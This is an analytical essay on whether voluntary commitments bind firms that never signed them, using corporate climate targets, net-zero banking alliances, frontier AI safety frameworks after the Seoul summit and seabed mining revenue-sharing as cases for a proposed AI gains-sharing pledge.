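A net-zero target is a promise to cut emissions to a minimum by a certain year, usually 2050, and offset the rest by removing carbon from the air. A company can announce one without anyone's approval. A science-based target is stricter because the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) must validate it. Smith and Moreno López describe SBTi in *Supplier Engagement Guidance* as a collaboration between the disclosure organisation CDP, the UN Global Compact, the World Resources Institute and the conservation group WWF.

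*Deep and Shallow Decarbonization in Supply Chains* (Beck and Pedraza, 2026) describes how SBTi validates a company's climate target. The company submits a standard inventory of its emissions and a plan to reduce them, usually over five to ten years, and pays a fee of up to $14,250. SBTi then judges whether the target is ambitious enough to match climate science. Approval does not guarantee that the company will meet the target.

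The inventory has three parts. Scope 1 is what the company emits itself, Scope 2 comes from producing the energy it buys, and Scope 3 is everything else in its value chain, including its suppliers' factories. If Scope 3 is more than 40% of the total, the company must set a target for that too. A clothing brand might emit 10 tonnes itself and 10 through its electricity, while its suppliers and customers emit 80. It can't make deep cuts in the combined 100 tonnes unless other firms emit less, so its pledge gives it a reason to pressure companies that haven't made one.

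A sharing pledge has no such feature, because a firm can keep it whatever its suppliers and rivals do.

### How far the targets have spread

At the end of 2025, 9,764 companies had validated climate targets, 40% more than a year earlier, and the total passed 10,000 in January 2026, according to SBTi (2026). More than half of the 9,764 were small companies or financial institutions. Among the Forbes Global 2000, a ranking of the world's largest public companies, 33% had a validated target, 2% had committed to set one, and 65% had done neither. Energy companies and utilities, which include many of the heaviest polluters, made up only 3% of the companies with validated targets.

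Net-zero targets that need no validation have spread much further. The table uses counts from Net Zero Tracker, a public database of such targets. The first three rows come from Sustainable Investor's *"Significant Share" of Firms Lacking Emission Reduction Targets*, and the last from NewClimate Institute's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025).

| Date | Large listed companies with a net-zero target | Share of those tracked |
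|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 417 | 21% |
| June 2022 | 702 | 35% |
| 2023 | 929 | 46% |
| September 2025 | About 1,250 | 63% |

This looks more like a norm cascade than anything in the Giving Pledge's history. The share passed a third in about 2022, roughly where Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to tip, and the table shows the fastest growth in the next year. But governments were adopting net-zero laws in the same period and large investors were asking for targets, so the companies may have been responding to that pressure rather than to one another. Net-zero targets, which don't need outside approval, also spread nearly twice as far as validated ones. At least 30% of these large companies have a net-zero target but no target that SBTi has approved.

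### What the signatories did

Bolton and Kacperczyk (2025), in *Firm Commitments*, found that companies cut their emissions after making a commitment, but the effect on emissions across all companies, including those that made no commitment, was small. Companies that committed tended to have lower emissions already, and those that most needed to cut were the most resistant. This is the sceptics' selection argument, and it also counts against the idea that early signatories lead other firms to follow.

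The selection is less clear in heavy industries. In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) studied about 2,000 large companies, mostly in high-emitting sectors. Within a sector, companies were somewhat more likely to adopt a net-zero target if they had higher total emissions or already managed climate issues well.

Dietz and Hastreiter then matched companies that adopted a target with similar companies that had not yet adopted one, and compared how their emissions changed. Two to three years after adoption, the adopters' emissions had fallen slightly more, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. A few years may be too short to test a target set for 2050. Sun and Jia (2025) found that a small portion of early adopters of science-based targets improved their carbon performance after four to five years, but the effect across all adopters was not always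 significant.

Expired targets are more revealing. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 633 met their target, 88 missed it, and 320 never disclosed the outcome. Finnair was among the companies that did not disclose the outcome, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Its 2020 target disappeared from its financial statements, and it announced new targets for 2025 and 2045.

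Some of the 320 firms that stopped reporting on a target had replaced it with a more ambitious one, so they had not always failed. But Jiang and colleagues could calculate the outcome for those of the 320 that had promised an absolute cut in emissions, and 63% of them would have missed their targets. The pandemic doesn't explain why firms stopped reporting, since only 15% of the missing targets disappeared in 2020 itself.

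The press covered three of the 88 missed targets, all at companies that had admitted the failures in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of media coverage after a company missed its target, and no rise in shareholder proposals on the environment. The same companies' ratings and media coverage had improved when they announced their targets.

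Two of the three failures that reached the news do suggest that publicity can hurt a company. Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx fell by about 6% and 4% relative to the market around the time of the articles, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, but if the pattern is real, investors punish companies for being honest. A firm without a pledge would conclude from all this that it could safely announce a target and had no great need to meet it.

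### Banks that promised to clean up their lending

A bank's climate pledge could directly affect companies that never made one, because most of the bank's emissions come from the companies it lends to. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) studied the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA), which by then had more than 138 members holding over 40% of the world's banking assets. Members promised to align their lending with net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for the most polluting sectors. Many borrowers had made no such promise, but the banks could cut their credit or press them to change.

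Sastry and colleagues found that the banks did neither. Using the European Central Bank's loan records, which cover nearly all lending to companies in the euro area, they tested whether members lent less than other banks did to the sectors they had targeted, relative to other sectors. The results rule out a reduction of more than 2.6%. Members also charged those sectors the same interest rates as before and did no more than other banks to finance renewable power.

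After a bank joined, the companies that depended on it for loans were no more likely to obtain a science-based target, and their verified emissions under the EU's carbon-trading system did not fall significantly. The banks' own environmental and social ratings rose. Members had been larger than other banks and had lent more to polluting sectors, so the banks that mattered most did join, much as the dirtier chemical firms had joined Responsible Care.

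Other researchers have found that some banks do withdraw credit. Sastry and colleagues cite an earlier version of *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* (Kacperczyk and Peydró, 2024) as evidence that lenders moved away from companies reporting high emissions. Part of the disagreement may come from which promise each study counts. *Decarbonization Commitments* (Kacperczyk, 2025) covers 22 banks that made their commitments through SBTi, a much smaller group than the alliance. The results also depend heavily on how researchers identify polluting borrowers. For the alliance, the loan records are the better evidence because they cover far more lending and use the sectors that the banks chose themselves.

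### Customers and their suppliers

Customers have had more success than banks in changing other firms' conduct. In *Socially Responsible Corporate Customers*, Dai, Liang and Ng (2018) studied 34,117 customer-supplier pairs in 50 countries between 2003 and 2015. When a customer's social responsibility rating was one standard deviation higher, its suppliers later performed about 8% better on social responsibility. Suppliers had no detectable influence on their customers.

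Dai and colleagues found that responsible companies choose responsible suppliers. To separate that choice from customers' influence on their suppliers, they looked at shareholder votes on social-responsibility proposals at the customer companies. Whether a proposal passes with 51% of the vote or fails with 49% is mostly luck, so the suppliers of the two companies should be similar before the vote. A year later, suppliers whose customers had narrowly passed a proposal scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those whose customers had narrowly rejected one. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average supplier from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

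Those ratings cover social responsibility in general, and a company can raise them with new policies alone. Beck and Pedraza instead tracked suppliers' emissions before and after SBTi approved a customer's target, and compared them with the emissions of suppliers whose customers had no approved target. By 2023, 1,664 companies had approved targets. They bought from more than 11,000 listed suppliers, so each approval exposed about seven other firms to some pressure.

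Among those suppliers, high emitters reduced their emissions per dollar of sales relative to comparable firms. Low emitters made no further cuts but bought more carbon offsets, which are credits for emission reductions made elsewhere. Many of these offsets came from poorly rated projects. This pattern makes sense if customers mainly watch their most polluting suppliers and the cleaner ones have few cheap cuts left to make.

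Only 7% of the suppliers with a committed customer had obtained an approved target of their own, compared with 2% of the others. The raw gap probably overstates the customers' influence, since firms that sell to large multinationals differ in other ways. The 93% without a target matter more here, because the norm spread to some of them even though they never formally adopted it. A count of signatories would leave out all of these suppliers, including the high emitters that cut their emissions because a customer had signed.

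Several other studies found the same pattern. *The Effect of Customer Demand for Carbon Disclosures Along Supply Chains* (Deng, 2025) found that suppliers' own emissions fell after their customers joined a CDP programme that asks suppliers for emissions data. *The Spillover Effect of Environmental Actions* reports a similar fall after customers made net-zero pledges. In *Corporate Disclosures for Green Supply Chains* (2024), suppliers cut emissions after a customer began publishing its Scope 3 figures. However, Homroy and Rauf, whom Beck and Pedraza cite, found that suppliers responded to customers' targets by adopting climate policies, often without a material cut in emissions.

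Most of this evidence covers who sells to whom, not what the contracts require, so it doesn't directly show why suppliers cut their emissions. The cuts were larger where the customer had more bargaining power or the supplier had less. We would expect this if suppliers feared losing business, but not if they cut emissions because they admired their customers.

Dai and colleagues found that customers had less influence over highly innovative suppliers, whose specialised work is hard to replace. The winner of a race to build AI would be an extreme case of such a supplier, which suggests that its customers would struggle to hold it to a pledge it never signed.

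### Imitation among rivals

Rivals can't pressure a firm by withholding orders, as customers can, so an effect among rivals would be better evidence of a norm. *Weather action*, a study of Chinese listed companies from 2008 to 2022, found that firms followed others in their industry in disclosing climate risks. They first watched the industry's leaders, then imitated their peers, influenced by social expectations, the need for finance and managers' concern for their reputations. The study also links this imitation to lower emissions.

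However, companies in the same industry share regulators, investors and energy prices, which can lead them to make similar changes at the same time without copying each other. Also, the study is about disclosing risks, which costs much less than meeting a target.

In Dietz and Hastreiter's data, companies without a net-zero target caught up with adopters between 2019 and 2023 on basic practices, such as publishing a climate policy, disclosing their Scope 1 and 2 emissions and making a board member responsible for climate issues. Imitation may not extend to harder practices, since these companies did not catch up on planning for different climate scenarios or charging their own divisions a price for carbon.

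This is probably the best evidence that a norm reached companies outside the pledge, but it only compares trends, and new disclosure rules could explain part of the result. Only the paperwork spread, so if AI companies behaved similarly, one that never signed might publish a policy on sharing its gains and put a director in charge of it, but pay out nothing.

### The end of the banking alliance

The finance alliances also show how quickly a pledge can lose its signatories. Sastry and colleagues cite reports from September 2022 that some American banks had threatened to leave the NZBA over legal risks and strict limits on fossil fuels proposed by a UN campaign. Republican state attorneys general soon argued that climate alliances broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict supply. They said banks or insurers that jointly promised to shrink their fossil-fuel business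 were making such an agreement.

The insurers gave way first. Many of the largest members of their net-zero alliance left in 2023, after a group of attorneys general demanded information about it, and the alliance closed in 2024. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shareholdings to reduce coal production. The companies denied the allegation.

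Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024. Between early December and 7 January 2025, the six largest American banks all left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. BlackRock left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative on 9 January, and the initiative suspended its work four days later.

The NZBA tried to keep its remaining members by asking less of them. Sustainable Investor's *Banking on Climate Action* reports that they voted for a more flexible framework with a weaker link to the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. HSBC left in July anyway, followed by Barclays and UBS in August. Barclays said that with most global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's plans. On 3 October 2025 the NZBA announced that it was closing.

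American political pressure most likely caused the first departures, given their timing, though most of the banks gave other reasons and said they would keep their own climate goals. The later departures look more like Granovetter's threshold model in reverse, with each bank leaving once enough others had left. HSBC and Barclays, both British, faced much less political pressure at home, but each exit made membership less valuable to the banks that remained.

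If joining had not changed what the banks lent, leaving probably changed little either. Targets outside finance also survived. The number of companies with net-zero targets was still rising in September 2025, and according to a statement from the Blavatnik School of Government, only fossil-fuel companies and their financiers were backtracking. Keeping the promise would also have cost those firms the most.

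An antitrust case against a sharing pledge would be weaker, because a company can give away profit without selling less of anything. But the attorneys general apparently succeeded without winning in court, because the prospect of years of litigation and hostile hearings was enough. A government that disliked where an AI company's money was going could make similar threats.

### What the law now requires

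Disclosure laws apply whether or not a company has pledged anything. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires large companies to report their emissions, climate risks and any targets, if climate change is a material issue for them. It was originally going to cover about 50,000 companies, but a reform completed in February 2026 excluded the great majority by limiting it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. It still covers some foreign companies with large sales in the EU.

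A second EU law, the due-diligence directive, came much closer to turning the pledge into a duty. Its original version would have required very large companies to adopt a plan for making their business compatible with the Paris Agreement, but the same reform deleted that requirement before it took effect. The rest of the directive will apply only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover.

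California requires American companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions if they do business in the state. Regulators set August 2026 as the first deadline for Scopes 1 and 2, and Scope 3 reporting is due to start in 2027. A companion law requires reports on climate risk from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but a federal appeals court blocked its enforcement in November 2025 while it considered a challenge. At the national level, the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped defending its climate disclosure rule in March 2025.

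None of these laws requires a company to cut its emissions. They could make it harder to drop a target quietly, but Jiang and colleagues found that targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure. The researchers suggest that companies under closer scrutiny may find it less damaging to withdraw a target than to be seen missing it.

The voluntary targets did not lead smoothly to binding law, but there is little sign that they prevented it. The cuts to European rules came mainly from worries about red tape and competitiveness. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that company commitments were less common in countries whose governments had made national ones. Firms may promise less when the state acts, or governments may see less need to act when firms promise more.

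Of all these channels, only pressure from customers has good evidence of changing what outsiders actually emitted. Imitation spread policies and reporting, banks barely used their power over borrowers, and the laws that survived mostly require disclosure. Customer pressure worked because customers had their own targets to meet and many suppliers depended on their business. The drafters of a sharing pledge could create a similar incentive by having signatories favour AI providers that share their gains, but this would put pressure on providers only while signatories had another provider to switch to.

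## Does a voluntary commitment become a duty for everyone? Frontier safety frameworks after Seoul

A frontier safety framework explains how a developer will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about those risks. Publishing one was voluntary when Anthropic released the first in September 2023. In September 2025, California made frameworks compulsory for every large frontier developer, including any that had never promised one.

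In a frontier safety framework, a company names a dangerous ability, explains how it will test for it, and commits to safeguards if a model turns out to have it. One threshold in Anthropic's policy, for example, was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical degree make and use a biological weapon. A model with that ability would need stronger controls on misuse and better protection against theft of its weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model.

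Many companies also promised to halt the release or development of a model if their safeguards were not good enough. METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. Nine included conditions for halting release, and eight for halting development. The promise to halt resembles a sharing pledge more than the other commitments do, because keeping it could cost a company a great deal of money.

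### What the companies promised

In July 2023, before any company had published a framework, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to search their models for dangerous behaviour, protect unreleased models from theft, and report what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies intended to follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

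At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the next, more specific round of commitments. Sixteen organisations agreed to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, which France hosted in February 2025. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined them on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline.

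Each signatory had to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level, and describe what it would do if it couldn't. In the extreme case, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. The text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allowed companies to change their approach if they published their reasons, and to withhold some commercially sensitive details. It set no penalties and appointed nobody to check compliance.

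Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who was then heading an international report on AI risks, welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. There was already some evidence for his view. Six months earlier, four developers had agreed to let the British government test their models before release, but Politico reported that three had not done so by late April 2024.

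### Who published a framework

METR's latest full count, from December 2025, lists twelve companies that have published frontier safety policies, all among the 20 Seoul signatories. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six other signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on a user's own device.

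The table shows the major developers, along with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese research institute.

| Developer | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published its own framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, as Google | May 2024, just before the summit |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | May 2024 | By February 2025 |
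| Nvidia | February 2025 | By December 2025 |
| Mistral | May 2024 | No |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | May 2024 | No |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | Not by December 2025 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | None known |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | No | July 2025, with Concordia AI |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so signing the commitments there can't explain them. Signing is a better explanation for Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which published theirs around the February 2025 deadline, because a company that only wanted to explain its safety work could have published in any month. Committing to a specific document by a set date seems to have got these companies to do more than a general promise would have, which is encouraging for anyone drafting a pledge to share AI's gains.

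But the deadline had no visible effect on several other signatories. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025. In July 2026, an expert panel graded nine developers' frameworks for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Two signatories, Z.ai (D−) and Mistral (F), got the same grades as Alibaba (D−) and DeepSeek (F), which never signed.

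### How far the practice spread beyond the signatories

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the clearest case of a developer publishing a framework without being one of the twenty signatories. It wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and they released a second version in July 2026. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for outcomes that a developer should never accept. The laboratory tested a range of models against those lines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none crossed a red line, though most were persuasive enough to cross a yellow one.

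This is a real example of the practice spreading, but the laboratory is a nonprofit that intended the framework partly as a template for other developers. It gave up much less than a company would by promising to hold back a profitable product.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments organised by a state-guided industry alliance. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that the text closely resembled the Seoul commitments, sometimes using identical language, and concluded that Seoul had probably inspired it directly. Only one of the 17, Zhipu, had signed at Seoul, so 16 companies made a similar promise without having signed the original.

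The costliest part did not travel with it. The Chinese companies promised to test their models, describe their limits and set up teams to manage risk. They did not promise to set red lines or to say what they would do if a model crossed one. Singer suggests that the government was reluctant to restrict an industry it was counting on for growth. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. DeepSeek did not sign the update, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

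Imitation is also only part of the explanation. Since August 2023, nine months before Seoul, China had required companies to pass a security assessment before releasing public chatbots. Many of the firms that promised to test their models before release were therefore already legally required to do so, although the official tests mostly covered content and security rather than catastrophic risks.

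Some Chinese developers have changed what they do without publishing a framework. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publicly releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) said that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide for the whole field on managing the risks of open weights, which nobody can recall after release.

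Moonshot never signed at Seoul, but Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* noted in October 2026 that the company had curbed the hacking ability of its Kimi model. A list of published frameworks would not show that change.

These cases do not show whether the companies were following a norm. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations at China's main AI conference, found that the country's leading labs generally treat safety as complying with rules. If so, they are paying more attention to their own regulator than to the companies that signed the Seoul pledge.

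### How well signatories kept their word

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offered rewards for reporting flaws in its AI. They looked for evidence in what each company had published through the end of 2024. The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30, and Apple lowest, with four.

The first seven companies to sign, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged about 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' normal practices were already closer to what they promised. This is the sceptics' selection argument, and it implies that in a cascade, companies that join mainly because others have may sign the same text but do less about it.

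However, joining early did not guarantee a high score, as Inflection signed in the first group and scored only 37%. High scores were more closely associated with membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety frameworks. Each of its six members scored at least two thirds, and no other company scored above 60%. Regular contact between members may have helped, but they are also among the richest AI companies and can afford more safety staff.

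The scores are probably too harsh in some places and too generous in others. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could score zero on a promise it had kept but not reported. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and companies have good reason not to publish details. Companies that made no images or audio, meanwhile, automatically passed the tests on labelling them. Wang and colleagues also scored only signatories. Without similar non-signatories for comparison, the study cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour.

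The Seoul frameworks have done no better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks, and the median was about 18%. A company that adopted the best practices its peers already used would have scored 54%. Developers could read one another's frameworks for free, so the gap suggests they copied the idea of having a framework more readily than the parts that would constrain them.

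Companies' own accounts of their progress can also mislead. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's answers to a survey. When the institute reviewed the company again the following summer, it found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release, and without one, crossing a threshold would not stop a release.

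### From promise to law

Legislators made the framework a legal duty while many companies were still failing to keep the voluntary commitment. California's law, SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must include thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that apply beyond them, both of which METR had found in the companies' own policies.

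| Law | Applies from | What it took from the voluntary frameworks | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publishing and following a framework with capability thresholds and safeguards | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publishing and following a framework for testing and managing catastrophic risks | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
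| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Testing models and reducing severe risks, with a framework as the standard way to comply | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market |

None of these laws depends on whether a company signed anything at Seoul. A developer that refused every pledge has the same duties as Anthropic once it is large enough. A start-up that signed but whose revenue is below SB 53's limit does not have to publish a framework under that law.

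The laws also add duties that go beyond the Seoul commitments. California requires companies to report incidents within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). California also protects employees who report dangers. Illinois requires audits, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes as the first that any state has required of these companies. The audits could address the weakness that outside checks seem to have fixed in Responsible Care.

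The American penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €200 billion in turnover, the maximum is €6 billion.

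The EU's rules are the best test of what happens to a company that refuses to sign, because they combine a law with a voluntary code. The AI Act sets the duties, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while the rest must show that they meet the same duties by other means.

Meta declined to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still required Meta to assess its most capable models and reduce their risks, though Meta did not have to follow the code's particular procedures. A purely voluntary scheme would have required nothing of a firm that refused to sign. By July 2026, Meta had published a more detailed framework and moved from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute reports that Meta, xAI and three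 other American developers expanded their frameworks as deadlines in the United States and the EU approached.

That timing suggests the law mattered, though the companies' models were also becoming much more dangerous, which gave them another reason to write more. Legal duties also do not guarantee results. Mistral, which is based in France and signed at Seoul, came last in the same index, and the reviewers were still urging it to publish a full framework.

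### The promise to stop

The promise to stop weakened even as the duty to publish grew stronger. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic had been the first company to publish a framework and had the highest grade for one. METR's *Published company policies* shows four more revisions to the policy since then.

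According to the Future of Life Institute, three other companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally by the summer of 2026. Some of the four now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers said these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The companies reasonably argue that if a careful developer pauses while a reckless one continues, the reckless one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. A company can also pause without having promised to. But a pledge puts little pressure on a rival if it stops binding its signatories whenever that rival refuses to match it, and in this case the companies outside the pledge influenced the signatories.

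The new laws did little to prevent the retreat. California requires developers to follow their frameworks but lets them choose their own thresholds. A developer can weaken its framework and follow the new version, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The EU's code is stricter because its signatories promise to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable, though the developer is still the first to judge whether they are.

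A company that had pledged to share its gains from AI could make the same argument about rivals that had promised nothing, and would be most tempted to do so when its profits came in.

### Whether the pledges caused the laws

The best evidence that the voluntary frameworks shaped later rules is the use of capability thresholds in the rules' wording, which is unusual in regulation. Most safety laws regulate a finished product or the harm it does, while capability thresholds require a company to decide in advance what it will do about abilities its models may not have yet. Companies and METR developed that approach in 2023, and legislators in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels adopted it within a few years. The EU's code also requires signatories to define at least one level of risk that their models have not reached.

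China provides an earlier example of the same process. In 2019 and 2020, the industry alliance behind the December 2024 commitments drew up recommendations and a pledge on self-discipline. According to Singer, these became the basis for national regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Zhang and colleagues now propose that China also make frontier safety frameworks compulsory. However, the alliance works under a government ministry, so its pledges may be an early stage of regulation rather than an independent cause of it.

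There is also good evidence that the laws would have come anyway. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the first framework. California's legislature was already considering a stricter bill, SB 1047, when the companies signed at Seoul. The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulation arrived, so the governments and companies involved already expected it. Public alarm about increasingly capable AI could have produced both the pledges and the laws.

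Most likely, the alarm created the demand for a law and the pledges shaped what the law required, which is still a large effect. Legislators could point to companies that already published frameworks, which made it hard for others to argue that the duty was impractical. Some signatories also had reason to want the same duty for their rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits Anthropic with supporting state legislation such as SB 53.

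The pledges may also have limited what legislators asked for. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and let the state sue over serious harm. California's governor vetoed it in September 2024, four months after Seoul, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them. There is no direct evidence that the pledges changed his mind. But the law he signed a year later mostly required what the leading companies already said they did. The voluntary standard provided the basis for a milder law, so the pledges may have weakened regulation without preventing it.

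### When the duty is to pay

A legislature would have a harder time doing the same with a sharing pledge. Most leading American developers had already written a framework when California acted, so the law added little to their costs. But no frontier developer has started paying a share of a windfall, and a law with the windfall clause's rates would cost the firm in the earlier example $251 billion a year.

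The penalties would have to be different too. A $1 million fine may be enough to make a company publish a document, but no company would pay $251 billion to avoid one. Even the EU's maximum fine would be too small unless the company's turnover was above about $8.4 trillion. A company with a turnover of $3 trillion, for example, would save $161 billion by paying the $90 billion fine instead. A government would need to collect the money as a tax, with the power to seize assets if the company refused to pay.

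Governments can also share a document more easily than money. A developer can write one framework and, with small changes, use it in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. Each government that joins adds little to the developer's costs, so the duty can spread without much conflict. But if five governments each claimed a tenth of the same profits, the company would lose half of those profits. Each new claim would give the company a stronger reason to move and the governments a reason to quarrel.

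A law could copy the safety model more closely by requiring every large AI developer to publish and follow a policy on sharing its gains. This would be much easier to pass than a tax, and it would reach companies that had refused every pledge. They would have to explain themselves in public, which would help campaigners and employees who wanted them to give more. But a company could comply by publishing a policy of keeping everything, and a company that had promised more could change its policy as the profits approached, as long as it published its reasons.

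## Do sharing rules reach those who refuse them? Seabed minerals and genetic data

Two international regimes go beyond disclosure and call for a share of the gains, one from deep-seabed minerals and the other from the genetic data of plants, animals and microbes. The United States has not joined the treaty behind either, so both can show how far a sharing rule reaches a rich country outside it.

### Minerals that belong to everyone

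Potato-sized lumps containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on parts of the Pacific floor, several kilometres down. In 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating the seabed outside national waters as the common heritage of mankind. The General Assembly endorsed the idea in 1970 with no votes against, and the United States voted for it.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned the principle into a treaty rule in 1982. No state may claim the international seabed, which is about half of the ocean floor, and nobody may acquire rights to its minerals except under the treaty. A company that wants to mine there needs sponsorship from a member state and a contract from the International Seabed Authority, which acts on behalf of humanity.

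The convention creates two main sharing duties. First, an applicant normally has to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal value, and the Authority chooses one half to reserve for developing countries or its own mining arm. Second, miners must pay the Authority, which has to share the money fairly among countries. Under one option in the 1982 text, a miner would have paid 5% of the metals' market value for ten years and 12% after that.

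President Ronald Reagan refused to sign because he objected to the compulsory transfer of mining technology, the limits on production and how little say the United States would have in decisions. Several other industrial countries also stayed out, so in 1994 negotiators rewrote the mining rules. They dropped the compulsory technology transfers and production limits, guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council, and replaced the fixed rates with a promise to keep payments in line with those for mines on land.

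Most of the other industrial holdouts then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it. Approval takes a two-thirds majority, and 34 senators, just enough to block it, had declared their opposition by 2012. Supporters had given up much of the original sharing rule and still failed to bring in the United States, the outsider they most wanted. Drafters of an AI sharing pledge would run the same risk if they softened it to attract the leading developer.

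### Decades of cheap restraint

Since 1980, a US law called the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act has let the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license companies to explore and mine the seabed in international waters. Congress meant the law to be temporary, until a treaty was ready. It included a tax on miners of 3.75% of a notional value set at a fifth of the metals' market value, or $7.5 million on $1 billion of metal. The money was meant to be shared internationally if the United States joined a treaty within ten years. The tax lapsed in 1990, before anyone had mined anything.

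The United States was not a member of the Authority but behaved much like one. NOAA gave exploration licences to four groups of companies in 1984 but issued no mining permits for the next four decades. American officials attended the Authority's meetings as observers and helped negotiate its rules.

But American restraint is weak evidence of a norm, because American companies had little reason to mine the seabed anyway. Metal was cheaper to mine on land, and nobody had shown that deep-sea mining could make a profit. The United States also had not accepted a duty to hold back. In 1983, Reagan said the country would follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the ocean, such as navigation, but that seabed mining remained a freedom open to every nation.

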